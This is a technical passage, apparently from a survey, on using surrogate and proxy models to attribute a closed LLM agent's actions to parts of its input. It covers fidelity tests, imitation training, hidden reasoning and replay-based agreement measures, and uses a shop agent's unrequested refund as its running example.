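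Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, make a stronger case for using a surrogate from a different model family. They studied twelve models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, a 685-billion-parameter model that activates only some of its parameters for each token. They explained the expensive models with LIME and SHAP, but used cheaper models to measure how deleting parts of the input changed the output. On average, the resulting explanations kept over 90% of the fidelity of explanations computed on the expensive models themselves and cost 88.2% less. For GPT-4o, small open models running locally cut the cost of LIME about 14-fold on sentiment analysis and 6-fold on a multiple-choice test.

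Fidelity here means how well a linear explainer predicts the target's outputs after random deletions, which is different from agreement between attributions. Suppose every part has an independent one-in-two chance of deletion. Let w_T be the weights of the target's best linear explainer and R its mean squared error. The surrogate's explainer has weights w_S, and its constant is set to suit the target. Its mean squared error on the target is then

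R + ¼ Σ (w_S,i − w_T,i)²

Suppose the memory entry and the tracking result have weights of 3 and 2 on the target but 2 and 3 on the surrogate, and R is 5 because the target's responses are far from linear. The target's own explainer has an error of 5 and the surrogate's has an error of 5.5, so the surrogate predicts the target only 10% worse but ranks the wrong part first. The 90% fidelity result therefore supports using a surrogate for tasks that need predictions, such as shortening a prompt without changing the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the surrogate identifies the right cause.

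The 90% also applies only to surrogates that pass a test on the task. Liu, Yu and colleagues compute explanations on both models for up to 50 inputs and, for each input, calculate

d = fidelity with the surrogate − 0.9 × fidelity with the target

They accept the surrogate for that task if the 99% confidence interval for the average d lies above zero. At 1,000 altered prompts per explanation, 50 explanations of GPT-4o require 50,000 queries and cost over $100, which the analyst pays only once per task. For free-text answers, they use a separate text-similarity model to compare the wording of the outputs, so the test can work with an API that returns no log-probabilities. The shop could adapt the test by recording whether each altered history leads to a refund. It could also compare the two sets of weights directly.

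The safest surrogate is a model post-trained to follow instructions and, for an agent, to call tools. The Qwen models without instruction training barely distinguished true from false on BoolQ at any size, so there is little for an attribution of their true-or-false answers to explain. Fine-tuning the surrogate further on the agent's own outputs brings other risks.

### Why training-data attribution is a different case

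Training-data attribution scores the examples a model learned from, instead of the parts of its input. An analyst might use it to find which photographs helped a classifier learn to recognise cats. It often relies on a second model, usually called a proxy, which can work well even when it differs greatly in size from the model it stands in for.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, trained proxies on the same data as the target and used each proxy's gradients to score every training example. To test the scores, they retrained the target on 50 random subsets of the data. For each subset, they summed the scores of its examples to predict how the retrained target would respond to a test example. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual responses, and it equals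 1 when the predicted order is perfect.

| Target | Proxy | Size relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 (images) | Same design | 1 | 0.324 |
| | Narrower ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.284 |
| | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| | Deeper ResNet-9 | 2.28 | 0.277 |
| | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 |
| | Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same design | 1 | 0.458 |
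| | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.448 |
| | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.287 |
| GPT-2 (text) | Same design | 1 | 0.169 |
| | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 |
| | GPT-2 design with 3.7 million parameters | 0.03 | 0.104 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that matching the target's architecture matters more than matching its size. Of their two large image proxies, for example, a deeper version of ResNet-9 did almost three times as well as a ResNet-18 with nearly the same number of parameters. But choosing a proxy from the same broad family doesn't guarantee a good match. ResNet-18 is also a residual network, and it did worse than a plain convolutional network about forty times smaller. In the music experiment, the proxy with more layers than the target lost over a third of the score, while the one with half as many layers lost almost nothing.

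They also trained proxies to imitate the target's outputs. This brought their outputs closer to the target's but hardly changed the attributions. ResNet-18's score, for example, rose only from 0.099 to 0.105.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025), which Zhang and colleagues build on, trained language models of various sizes on ten collections of text and checked whether the collections that helped a small model also helped a large one. A 57-million-parameter model, trained with 175 times less computation than the 760-million-parameter reference, tracked the reference closely on most tests. A model trained with 370 times less computation matched it poorly on two question-answering tests. In a separate experiment on ImageNet photographs, using proxies up to 1,000 times smaller than the target lowered the LDS only from 0.21 to 0.19.

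These results may not carry over to input attribution. The proxy and the target learn from the same examples, and those examples are what the method scores. An outsider explaining a closed agent doesn't have its training data and needs to score parts of a log, which aren't training examples. Two models could benefit from the same training data and still respond differently when someone deletes a memory entry from a log.

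The LDS also averages over many retrained copies of the target. Zhang and colleagues point out that it therefore tests attributions for a design and a training procedure, and cannot test them for one particular trained model. The shop's agent is one such model, and if a random feature of its training made it sensitive to praise for refunds, averaging over retrained copies could hide the sensitivity the shop needs to find.

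A proxy can also have a high relative score but a low absolute one. DistilGPT2 achieves 97% of the score of a proxy with GPT-2's own design, but that score is only 0.169. Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for ImageNet and note that better methods could change the trade-off between proxy size and attribution quality.

They also found that some small proxies did no better than random guessing on a test, yet their losses still rose and fell with the large model's when the training data changed. A surrogate that can't perform the task, such as Qwen2.5-0.5B on BoolQ, is much less promising for attribution to inputs than for attribution to training data.

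### What to choose

If a closed agent has no open relative, the analyst can reasonably shortlist instruction-trained models that are as large as the budget allows, can use tools and can fit the whole log in their context window. If the agent's API returns log-probabilities, the analyst can rank the candidates by prediction fidelity. On BoolQ, this ranked pairs of models in nearly the same order as attribution fidelity did. If the API returns only text, the analyst can compare how often each candidate and the agent change their action after the same deletions.

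| Choice | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Use a smaller model from the target's family to shortlist important passages | Correlations of 0.88 to 0.94 and 85% of outliers found in *AttriBoT* | Strong for question answering on texts averaging up to about 4,100 tokens, indirect for agents' logs |
| Do not assume that a relative relies on the same words | Overlaps of 0.17 to 0.57 between Llama-2 models in Rai and colleagues | Moderate, with no ceiling and no separation of size from fine-tuning |
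| Prefer a larger surrogate, especially for judgements | Recovery of outliers falls with size in *AttriBoT*, and the smallest Qwen model did worst in Chlenski and colleagues | Moderate |
| Prefer the target's family to another | Mismatched surrogates did "somewhat" worse in *AttriBoT*, with a small difference on BoolQ | Weak to moderate, because several features differ at once |
| Test a surrogate from another family on the task before using it | Over 90% of the target's fidelity after testing in Liu, Yu and colleagues | Strong for predicting outputs, weaker for ranking causes |
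| Choose a version trained to follow instructions | Qwen models without this training barely separated true from false | Strong for yes-or-no questions |
| Choose a context window that holds the whole log | Dropping old text gives false zeros and mixed scores | Certain that the error occurs, unknown how large it is |
| Keep system, user and tool text in their original roles | Models learn to treat these roles differently | Plausible, without a direct measurement |
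| Match architecture before size | The LDS figures from Zhang and colleagues | Moderate for training-data attribution, weak for attribution to inputs |

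## Training a surrogate to imitate the agent

If no existing model behaves enough like the agent, the shop can fine-tune one on records of what the agent did. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect trajectories and cut each run into pairs of a history and the agent's next output. Keep the unwanted runs. In one of their experiments, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, kept only the 2,970 of 4,000 runs in which GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, had solved its task. That makes sense for training a capable agent, but a shop that dropped its bad runs would lose the refunds it wants to explain.
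2. Choose what to imitate: the actions, the full text including any reasoning, or the agent's probabilities.
3. Fine-tune an open model that can already follow instructions and call tools.
4. Test it on tasks that the training data does not contain. Whole tasks should go on one side of the split or the other, because two steps of one run share most of their history.

Some providers' terms restrict training other models on their outputs, so the shop should check them first.

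### What each loss leaves open

To imitate actions, the training minimises

−Σ log p_S(a | H)

over the logged pairs. With unlimited data, this sum is smallest when the surrogate's probabilities equal the agent's on the kinds of history in the log. But a log usually contains each history once, with one action. If the agent would issue a refund 30% of the time after some history, the surrogate can learn the 30% only by treating similar histories alike, and its pre-training largely determines which ones it treats as similar.

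To imitate the full text, the loss also covers the reasoning r that comes before the action:

−Σ [log p_S(r | H) + log p_S(a | H, r)]

The second term can be small even if the surrogate ignores the memory entry. If the reasoning includes a sentence about past refunds earning high ratings, the surrogate can predict the refund from that sentence alone. Imitating more text doesn't always produce a better agent. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on Luna's actions in a test environment of everyday apps, and it solved 35.1% of new tasks. When the training text also included Luna's visible comments around the actions, it solved 5.6%.

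To imitate probabilities, the surrogate learns from the agent's whole distribution over next tokens y at each position h:

Σ p_T(y | h) log [p_T(y | h) / p_S(y | h)]

The surrogate can now learn the 30% from one history, because the loss includes tokens that the agent might have produced but did not. Computing this loss requires the agent's log-probabilities, and if the API returns them only for the most likely tokens, the loss can cover only those.

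All three losses are sums over logged histories, so none includes the imitation error on a history with a part removed. The two-input example showed that a surrogate can match every log and still credit the wrong input. Training on logs can also make an attribution worse. The earlier surrogate scored the refund 5 too low both with and without the memory entry, so its errors cancelled. If training removes the error on the full history but leaves an error of −2 on the history without the entry, the surrogate imitates the agent better on both histories, but the error in the entry's attribution grows from 0 to 2.

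### Adding deletions that the agent has answered

The remedy is to delete parts of logged histories, ask the agent for its next action after each altered history, and add the answers to the training data. If ℓ is any of the losses above, the new total is

Σ ℓ(H) + μ Σ ℓ(H∖i)

where μ sets the weight of the altered histories. For 500 histories of 20 parts each, deleting every part once takes 10,000 queries. Each query asks only for the next action, so the shop doesn't have to run any tools or pay out money. One answer per query is enough for the action loss, because training averages over similar cases, but a rare change in behaviour may then get lost in the noise. Fifty answers each would take 500,000 queries.

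An older experiment suggests that the added term can matter a lot. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) explained four small classifiers that give restaurant reviews one to five stars. They used reviews that people had rewritten to change one aspect, such as the food. Their proxy learned to match the classifier on each original review. It also learned to predict the classifier's output for the rewritten review from the original and a marker for the change.

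They then measured the distance between the predicted and actual changes in the classifier's output. For BERT, one of the four classifiers, the best earlier methods had an error of 0.74. The proxy's error was 0.63 when trained on pairs of existing reviews that differed in one aspect, and 0.45 when trained on the human rewrites. Giving the same rewrites to an earlier method as ordinary extra data lowered its error only from 0.74 to 0.73. That method also had a much simpler design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

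Each proxy also started from the weights of the classifier it was meant to explain, an advantage nobody outside the provider has with a closed agent. The proxies still predicted their own behaviour better than the classifier's. For one classifier, using the version that stores each aspect in a fixed part of the network, Wu and colleagues found an error of 0.54 when they compared the proxy's predictions with the classifier's behaviour and 0.42 when they compared them with the proxy's own behaviour.

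In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) compare a surrogate that starts from the agent's weights with one that doesn't. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: B", removed the hint, and recorded whether its answer changed and to what. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict these outcomes. The Qwen3-8B copy predicted the outcome exactly in 83.4% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 58.1%. Without this training, Qwen3-8B did so in 8.9%.

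Like Llama in this experiment, a surrogate for a closed agent is a different model from the agent it imitates. Training it on the agent's answers to inputs with deleted text helps, but the difference between the models can still lower its performance by 25 percentage points. The experiment also removed only one kind of text, always from the same place. A surrogate that has learned how the agent responds to missing memory entries may not correctly predict how it responds to a missing tracking result, so the test set should include kinds of deletion that the training set does not.

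### Energy-based surrogates

A surrogate that only has to score existing text doesn't need to be able to write any. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, trained such models to explain Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o-mini. Their system has 181 million parameters and needs only the target's text. It gives each pair of a prompt x and a response y an energy E(x, y), which should be low if the two belong together. With h(x, y) = exp(−E(x, y) / τ), where τ is a constant, the loss for a real pair is

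−log [h(x, y) / (h(x, y) + Σ h(x′, y′))]

The sum runs over wrong pairs (x′, y′). Some combine the real prompt with an answer from a person or another model, which teaches the surrogate the target's style. The others, which carry 90% of the weight, are made by deleting sentences from prompts and responses, then pairing what is left of one example's prompt with what is left of another's response. They teach the surrogate which prompt content goes with which response content.

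A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences responsible for a chosen response sentence. Its training favors a small selection that has low energy with the response sentence, while the rest of the prompt has high energy with it. Once trained, the network explains a response in one pass without querying the target.

The shortened prompts in the main loss resemble the answered deletions described above, but the surrogate sees each one with a piece of the target's response to the full prompt. It therefore learns which texts match, not how the target responds when a sentence is missing. A later stage sends some shortened prompts to the target and updates the surrogate with the new responses, though Rezaee and colleagues found this stage optional on standard benchmarks.

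They tested the explanations on prompts that list facts about a person and ask for a short biography. The target wrote the biography again, once from only the selected facts and once without them. The score is how well the original sentence survives in the first case minus how well it survives in the second. For Llama, the results under three measures of survival were:

| Method | Logical entailment | Similarity of meaning | Target's log-likelihood |
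|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based surrogate | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Matching words in prompt and response | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| LIME, querying the target | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

For Gemma, word matching did best on all three measures, followed by the surrogate and then random selection. The surrogate clearly beat random selection, so it does find sentences that affect the target. But word matching, which uses no information about the target beyond the response, did much better than the surrogate on two of the three measures.

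Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as the main measure because the other two give higher scores to copied wording. That is a fair concern, but the target's log-likelihood is also the quantity used to compute leave-one-out attributions. The entailment measure has its own weakness, because it drops the verdict "neither" and so has to classify a new biography that omits a fact as either entailing or contradicting it.

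The paper's test that comes closest to measuring attribution fidelity compares each method's ranking of sentences with leave-one-out results from the target. The surrogate scored 0.625 and word matching scored 0.864, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

GPT-4o-mini is the only closed model of the three, and the paper reports no deletion test for it. Instead, Rezaee and colleagues asked five language models, including GPT-4o-mini, which prompt sentences mattered. The surrogate's top sentence was among each model's highest-rated ones in 64–75% of cases. In one prompt, titled "fuel octane", a user asks what happens if they put a certain fuel in their Nissan. The surrogate assigns 0.88 of the credit to the title and 0.12 to the question, while two language models assign nothing to the title and 0.70 to the question. Deleting each sentence and asking GPT-4o-mini again would have shown which attribution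 was closer to what it relied on. The results therefore measure agreement about which sentences are relevant, and the surrogate's fidelity to GPT-4o-mini remains unknown.

### A decision tree that imitates a scripted agent

Decision trees are the simplest surrogates that people train this way. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* uses DAgger, an imitation procedure that minimises a tree's expected disagreement with the agent. DAgger adds situations that are missing from the ordinary log, but only those that come up when the tree acts. If the shop's software always loads the memory entry when a parcel is late, the training data will never include a late parcel without the entry.

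The agents in the experiments were scripts, so the true reason for each action was available for comparison. In one environment, an engineer and a medic search 20 rooms for victims, some of them under rubble. GPT-4 turned the decision tree's chain of tests into a written explanation. In the hardest cases, an agent scripted to explore every room before doing anything else made a move that an agent putting rescue first would also have made. When GPT-4 was given the tree's tests, it named the right strategy in 90% of 20 such cases. When it was given only a sample of the agent's past actions, or no information about the agent's behaviour, it was never right, because it assumed the agent was putting rescue first.

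So an imitator can capture something about a particular policy that a sensible guess would miss. It is less reliable on details, since in the same cases the explanation named the agent's specific goal only 35% of the time. Readers may not catch such errors, because the 29 participants in a user study could not reliably spot false statements in the explanations. The paper also states that the explanations are not guaranteed to represent the agent's actual decision process. An LLM agent would be a harder case than these scripts, which act on a short list of facts such as which rooms are unexplored.

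### Reasoning that the surrogate never sees

Many closed agents reason before they act, and their APIs hide the reasoning. OpenAI's API returns the reasoning encrypted, with at most a readable summary, and the developer's software can send the encrypted text back with the next request. Reasoning from an early step can therefore influence a much later action. If R is the hidden reasoning so far, the agent acts according to p_T(a | H, R), but the log contains only H.

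Suppose the shop's agent reads the memory entry at step 2 and decides, in its encrypted reasoning, to issue a refund if the parcel is late. At step 6 the tracking result shows a delay, and the agent issues the refund. A surrogate could predict this refund perfectly from the memory entry and the tracking result. Suppose the analyst then deletes the memory entry from the history at step 6 but leaves the encrypted reasoning in place. The agent still issues the refund, and the entry's attribution for the agent is 0. The surrogate has only the visible text, so its refund score might fall by 3. The fidelity gap would then be 3, although the surrogate made no error on the log.

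If the analyst also removes the encrypted reasoning and lets the agent think again, the agent's score may fall by 3 too. Both deletions are legitimate. Keeping the reasoning shows what the last step depended on given the agent's earlier thoughts, while removing it shows what the decision depended on overall. The analyst has to choose one and collect the training answers in the same way.

Results from Kopiczko and colleagues give an idea of how far imitators fall short of such agents. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B on the runs of two stronger models, Luna and Qwen3.6-27B, and tested them on AppWorld, with 168 tasks in everyday apps, and SWE-bench Verified, with 500 software problems. One version of the training data contained only the actions. Another added a short summary of the stronger model's reasoning before each action. For Luna, these summaries came from OpenAI's API. Because Qwen3.6-27B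 is open, they could also train on its full reasoning. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Teacher and test | Teacher | Student | Before training | Actions only | Actions and summaries | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, AppWorld | 89.3 | 4B | 7.3 | 35.1 | 48.2 | Hidden |
| | | 32B | 11.5 | 44.4 | 59.1 | Hidden |
| Luna, SWE-bench | 88.2 | 4B | 2.7 | 18.0 | 27.8 | Hidden |
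| | | 32B | 5.8 | 27.8 | 35.2 | Hidden |
| Qwen3.6-27B, AppWorld | 60.7 | 4B | 7.3 | 17.9 | 34.5 | 29.2 |
| | | 32B | 11.5 | 25.4 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-bench | 69.3 | 4B | 2.7 | 5.5 | 15.1 | 3.9 |
| | | 32B | 5.8 | 14.3 | 21.7 | 21.1 |

Training on actions alone improves task success in every row, and adding summaries raises it by another 4 to 17 percentage points. But even the best imitator of Luna fails at least a third of the AppWorld tasks that Luna solves. These figures don't measure attribution, or even agreement on individual actions. A student can solve a task with different actions from the agent's, or fail it because of one wrong step among many good ones.

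Shuffling the summaries among the steps removed most or all of the gain, so their content matters, but it doesn't have to be the agent's real reasoning. For Qwen3.6-27B on AppWorld, Kopiczko and colleagues replaced the summaries with explanations written afterwards from the task, the latest observation and the action, and the 4B student still got about two thirds of the gain. A surrogate can therefore become more successful by learning plausible reasons, so higher success is not evidence that it acts for the agent's reasons.

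The students also reason in their own way. After training on actions alone, the 4B student's reasoning had a median length of 219 tokens per step, compared with 66 for the teacher, and it kept its old habit of opening with "Okay". This complicates attribution, because the probability of an action is now an average over everything the surrogate might think first:

p_S(a | H) = Σ p_S(r | H) p_S(a | H, r)

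The analyst would have to sample new reasoning for every deletion. Turning the reasoning off takes less compute, but it changes the surrogate. The 32B student trained with summaries solved 21.7% of the SWE-bench tasks with reasoning and 5.1% without it.

### When the training is worth its cost

Training a surrogate saves queries only if the shop has many similar decisions to explain. Rezaee and colleagues count 20,000 queries for training theirs and 1,000 per prompt for LIME, so the totals are equal at 20 prompts. The 20,000 equals the number of prompt–response pairs they collected, so it seems to leave out the later queries with shortened prompts. Leave-one-out needs fewer queries than LIME. The study's prompts average about 15 sentences, so leave-one-out needs only 16 queries per prompt if the API returns log-probabilities, and training matches that total at 1,250 prompts. If the API returns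 only text and the analyst repeats each query 50 times, training matches it at 25 prompts.

To explain a single unrequested refund, the shop should query the agent directly. If it has thousands of refunds to explain each month, it could reasonably train a surrogate, provided that it uses some of its queries to record how the agent responds when parts of the input are deleted. Training is hardest to justify when only the logs remain, for example because the provider has retired the model. The shop can then improve the surrogate's predictions, but it can't train or check the surrogate on how the agent responded to missing inputs.

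None of these studies measures a language model's attribution fidelity before and after it learns to imitate an LLM agent. The closest result comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that imitation hardly changed a proxy's training-data attributions. Researchers could test this directly with an open agent by comparing its leave-one-out scores on new tasks with those of three versions of one surrogate: untrained, trained on logs, and trained on logs plus the agent's answers after deletions. If only the third version improved on the untrained one, analysts would know that ordinary imitation training does little for attribution, however well the surrogate predicts the log.

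## Comparing the surrogate's actions and trajectories with the agent's

An analyst who has the agent's logs can check whether a surrogate acts like the agent, even if the agent's API returns only text. The analyst can do this with a replay or a free run. In a replay, the surrogate receives the history the agent had at each step, regardless of what the surrogate chose earlier, and the analyst records which action it takes or what probability it gives the agent's action. In a free run, the surrogate starts from the same customer request and acts by itself, so its own actions become part of the history.

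A replay needs only the log, but a free run also needs something to answer the surrogate's tool calls. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a stored list of replies is not enough, because a model may make a call that is not in the recorded run. The shop would need a simulated order system with a rule for unexpected calls, reset before each run. The paper calls such a setup "controlled replay", although the model acts freely in it.

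### What to record

Action agreement is how often, or how closely, the surrogate's action matches the agent's after the same history. Requiring an exact match gives no credit to a tool call that gets only some of its arguments right. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, who used small models to answer auditors' questions about GPT-4.1, score a call 0 if it uses a different tool and otherwise compute F1 over the arguments. Suppose the agent refunds $40 on an order and gives "late parcel" as the reason. A surrogate that refunds $45 on the same order for the same reason gets two of the three arguments right and scores 0.67. A surrogate that sends a status update instead scores 0 because it uses a different tool.

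The likelihood of the recorded action, log p_S(aₜ | Hₜ), is more sensitive. Two surrogates might both prefer a status update, but if one gives the refund a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.0001, the first is much closer to an agent that issued it. Adding up these terms over a run gives

Σₜ log p_S(aₜ | Hₜ)

This is the log-probability that a free run of the surrogate would reproduce the recorded run exactly, provided the tools and the customer respond the same way.

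The surrogate and the agent have the same history until the first step of divergence, so a replay already shows where a free run is likely to diverge. The free run adds only what happens afterwards. The histories then differ, so comparing the two models' actions at the same step no longer compares responses to the same input.

The final outcome, such as whether the customer got a refund, is the easiest to compare but can hide large differences in behavior. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) reports on clinical agents that handled each case five times. In 38 groups of reruns, the agent's medical orders differed, but the runs were either all judged successes or all judged failures. In 36 of those groups, every run was judged a failure, so runs with the same outcome had gone wrong in different ways.

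### Why free runs drift apart

Suppose the surrogate agrees with the agent on 95% of steps in a replay. If disagreements are independent, a 20-step free run matches the agent's from start to finish with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and about half of the runs diverge by step 14. If disagreements cluster in certain tasks, more runs match in full. For example, a surrogate that agrees on every step in half of the tasks and on 90% of steps in the other half also averages 95%, but 56% of its runs are identical to the agent's.

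One disagreement can also lead to others. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classic result on this, for programs that learn by imitating an expert. Suppose the imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, in the situations that the expert encounters. Over T steps of its own run, it can then make as many as T²ε mistakes on average, instead of the Tε that one might expect. A mistake can take the imitator into a situation the expert never encountered, where its training gives it no guidance. The probability of at least one mistake by step t is at most tε, and in the worst case every later step is wrong too, so the expected number of mistakes is at most

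ε + 2ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ T²ε

With ε = 0.05 and T = 20, T²ε equals 20, so the bound allows a mistake at every step of the run. Because T²ε can exceed T, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes the bound as the smaller of the two. If the surrogate has an independent 5% chance of error at each step until its first mistake, and gets every later step wrong, it makes 7.8 mistakes on average, compared with 1 in a replay.

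However, many mistakes are easy to repair. For example, a surrogate that looks up the wrong order can look up the right one at the next step. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if an imitator makes mistakes at rate ε on its own runs of T steps, and each mistake adds at most u to the total loss, the extra loss is at most uTε, so it grows at most in proportion to the length of the run.

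Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that an imitator trained only on logged actions can avoid quadratic growth in its reward shortfall. The upper bound on the shortfall grows only linearly if the imitator trains on log-probabilities, uses the same weights at every step and copies an expert that always responds the same way to the same situation. Quadratic growth remains possible in the worst case for experts that act partly at random, as LLM agents usually do. The guarantees also assume that the imitator could in principle copy the expert exactly, which may not be true of a surrogate whose design differs from the agent's. They cover only total reward, so an imitator can meet them while taking a different route from the expert's.

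Drift matters less for attribution than it might seem from these numbers, because a leave-one-out score uses only the agent's recorded history and edited copies of it. If the surrogate goes off course at step 3 of a free run, its behaviour at step 15 of that run is therefore poor evidence about its attribution for the agent's fifteenth action. Free runs matter more when an analyst wants the surrogate to predict how a run would have continued. *Causal Agent Replay* supports comparing such continuations by keeping the recorded run up to a chosen step and letting a different model act from there.

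### How often the agent agrees with itself

The agent may not repeat its own actions when rerun. If it agrees with its own rerun on 97% of steps, two 20-step runs are identical with probability 0.97²⁰, or 54%. An analyst who reported only that 64% of the surrogate's runs differed from the agent's would make the surrogate look worse than it is, since 46% of the agent's own reruns would differ too. The surrogate matches the agent on 95% of steps, only two percentage points less than the agent matches itself.

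Real agents vary a good deal between runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, with the usual random sampling and with simulated tools that always gave the same reply to the same call. Yagubyan measured the similarity of two runs' tool sequences as 1 minus the ratio of their edit distance (insertions, deletions and substitutions) to the length of the longer sequence. This similarity averaged 0.87. The overlap in the tool calls' arguments averaged 0.69 and fell to 0.52 on vague requests. Of the pairs of runs that diverged, 60% did so within the first two steps.

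Many of the differences in arguments were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitalization. An analyst should treat such variants as equal when counting disagreements. Free text needs an even looser comparison, because fewer than 5% of the final replies matched word for word.

Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose the likeliest token each time, reduces this variation but often doesn't remove it, because rounding errors and the way servers process requests together can still change a token. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that runs diverged early even at this setting. In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B produced 93 identical tokens of reasoning, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. Their first searches after that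 differed, and only the second run solved the task.

The amount of variation depends on the model, so the shop has to measure the baseline on its own agent. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) counts distinct action sequences in five runs per question at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3 and GPT-5 averaged 1.4, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same actions every time.

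These studies all let the agent run freely. For a replay, the baseline is how often the agent repeats its recorded action when given the same history. *Causal Agent Replay* reports a similar figure, the action-match rate. Sampling the agent's action ten times at each step of a 20-step run takes 200 queries, and no tool has to run because each query only produces the next action.

Self-agreement is a reference point that a surrogate can exceed. Suppose that after some history the agent issues a refund 70% of the time and sends a status update 30% of the time. Two choices sampled from the agent match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A surrogate that always issues a refund matches the agent 70% of the time, even though its policy is different. To avoid rewarding such a surrogate, the analyst should sample from the surrogate too and compare how often each model takes each action.

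The likelihood of the recorded actions needs a baseline as well. Averaged over the agent's possible actions, it satisfies

−E[log p_S(a | H)] = entropy of p_T + KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

The entropy measures how unpredictable the agent is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. If the agent chooses evenly between two actions, even a perfect surrogate has an average log loss of 0.69. A surrogate that gives the refund a probability of one half when the agent always issues it has the same average loss, but all of it is due to the surrogate's error.

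### When the surrogate would not have taken the action

It seems reasonable to distrust an explanation of a refund that comes from a model that would hardly ever have issued one. For the likelihood gain, which reveals the history part by part, this argument has an exact form. Let H≤0 be the text that the analyst starts from, such as the system instructions. When the gains are added up, the intermediate terms cancel:

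Σᵢ gain(i) = log p(a | H) − log p(a | H≤0)

Subtracting the target's version from the surrogate's gives the sum of the fidelity gaps in terms of the imitation error e:

Σᵢ gap(i) = e(H) − e(H≤0)

Suppose both models give the refund a probability of 0.001 after the system instructions alone. After the full history, the target gives it 0.9 and the surrogate still gives it 0.001. The target's gains then add up to ln 900, or 6.8, and the surrogate's to 0. The surrogate's scores can't explain why the refund became likely in the target, because it stayed unlikely in the surrogate. If the history has eight parts after the system instructions, at least one part's score must be wrong by 0.85 or more.

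If the surrogate's score is 6.8 too low at both the start and the end, the gaps add up to 0 and the mismatch may be harmless, as with the unusual format for refund calls in the earlier example. A very low probability for the recorded action is therefore a strong warning only if the surrogate's error arose during the history. The attributions can still be wrong when the scores agree at both ends, because that agreement fixes the sum of the gains but not how they are divided between the memory entry and the tracking result.

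*AttriBoT* relies on this harmless kind of mismatch, since its small model "does not need to produce the response" (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel). The small model's scores correlate highly with the target's, which suggests that such mismatches are common when models answer questions from a supplied text.

### Agreement and attribution quality in five models

An appendix to the study of auditors' questions compares action agreement with attribution quality. Liu and colleagues used the part of their benchmark in which the agent was Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, so they could compute attributions on the agent as well as on surrogates. They tested five model configurations, including Qwen3.5-9B itself. For each, they measured action agreement by replay, using the F1 score described above, and checked how well its attributions matched the annotated sources and chains of evidence.

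Liu and colleagues found that attribution quality did not rise steadily with action agreement, either for their gradient method or for leave-one-out. Granite models with 2 and 8 billion parameters reproduced the recorded actions much less often than Qwen3.5-9B, but ranked the annotated sources higher with the gradient method. Models with limited agreement still did better than random rankings. The paper concludes that a model's usefulness for attribution "is not determined solely by its ability to reproduce the acting model's action".

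That conclusion is sound for finding the steps that annotators marked, but the higher scores also prove that the Granite models were not always faithful to the agent. Attributions computed on Qwen3.5-9B have a fidelity gap of zero by definition. If a Granite model had ranked the steps in the same order as Qwen3.5-9B on every question, it would have received the same score. It scored higher, so its rankings must differ from the agent's on at least some questions.

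In the earlier example of a confirmation request, the gradient method might rank the customer's last message first on Qwen3.5-9B and the policy clause first on Granite. If the annotators had marked the clause, Granite would score higher, even if the agent's request depended on the message.

Five points are also too few to rule out a relationship between agreement and quality. A correlation would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and these models differ in family and size as well as in agreement. Each point also averages over many actions, so we can't tell from them whether a model's attributions are better for the actions it reproduces than for the others. Liu and colleagues could test this by splitting each model's questions into those two groups. They could also measure fidelity by comparing each model's rankings with those from Qwen3.5-9B instead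 of with the annotations. Neither analysis would require new agent runs.

### Four combinations of action and attribution

A surrogate's attribution can be right or wrong whether or not the surrogate takes the same action as the agent. In this invented example, the numbers are log-odds of a refund over a status update, so a model with a positive number prefers the refund. An attribution is right if it equals the agent's.

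| Model | Full history | Without memory entry | Without tracking result | Attribution, memory entry | Attribution, tracking result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 2 | −2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| A: same action, right | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| B: same action, wrong | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| C: different action, right | −3 | −7 | −4 | 4 | 1 |
| D: different action, wrong | −3 | −3 | −4 | 0 | 1 |

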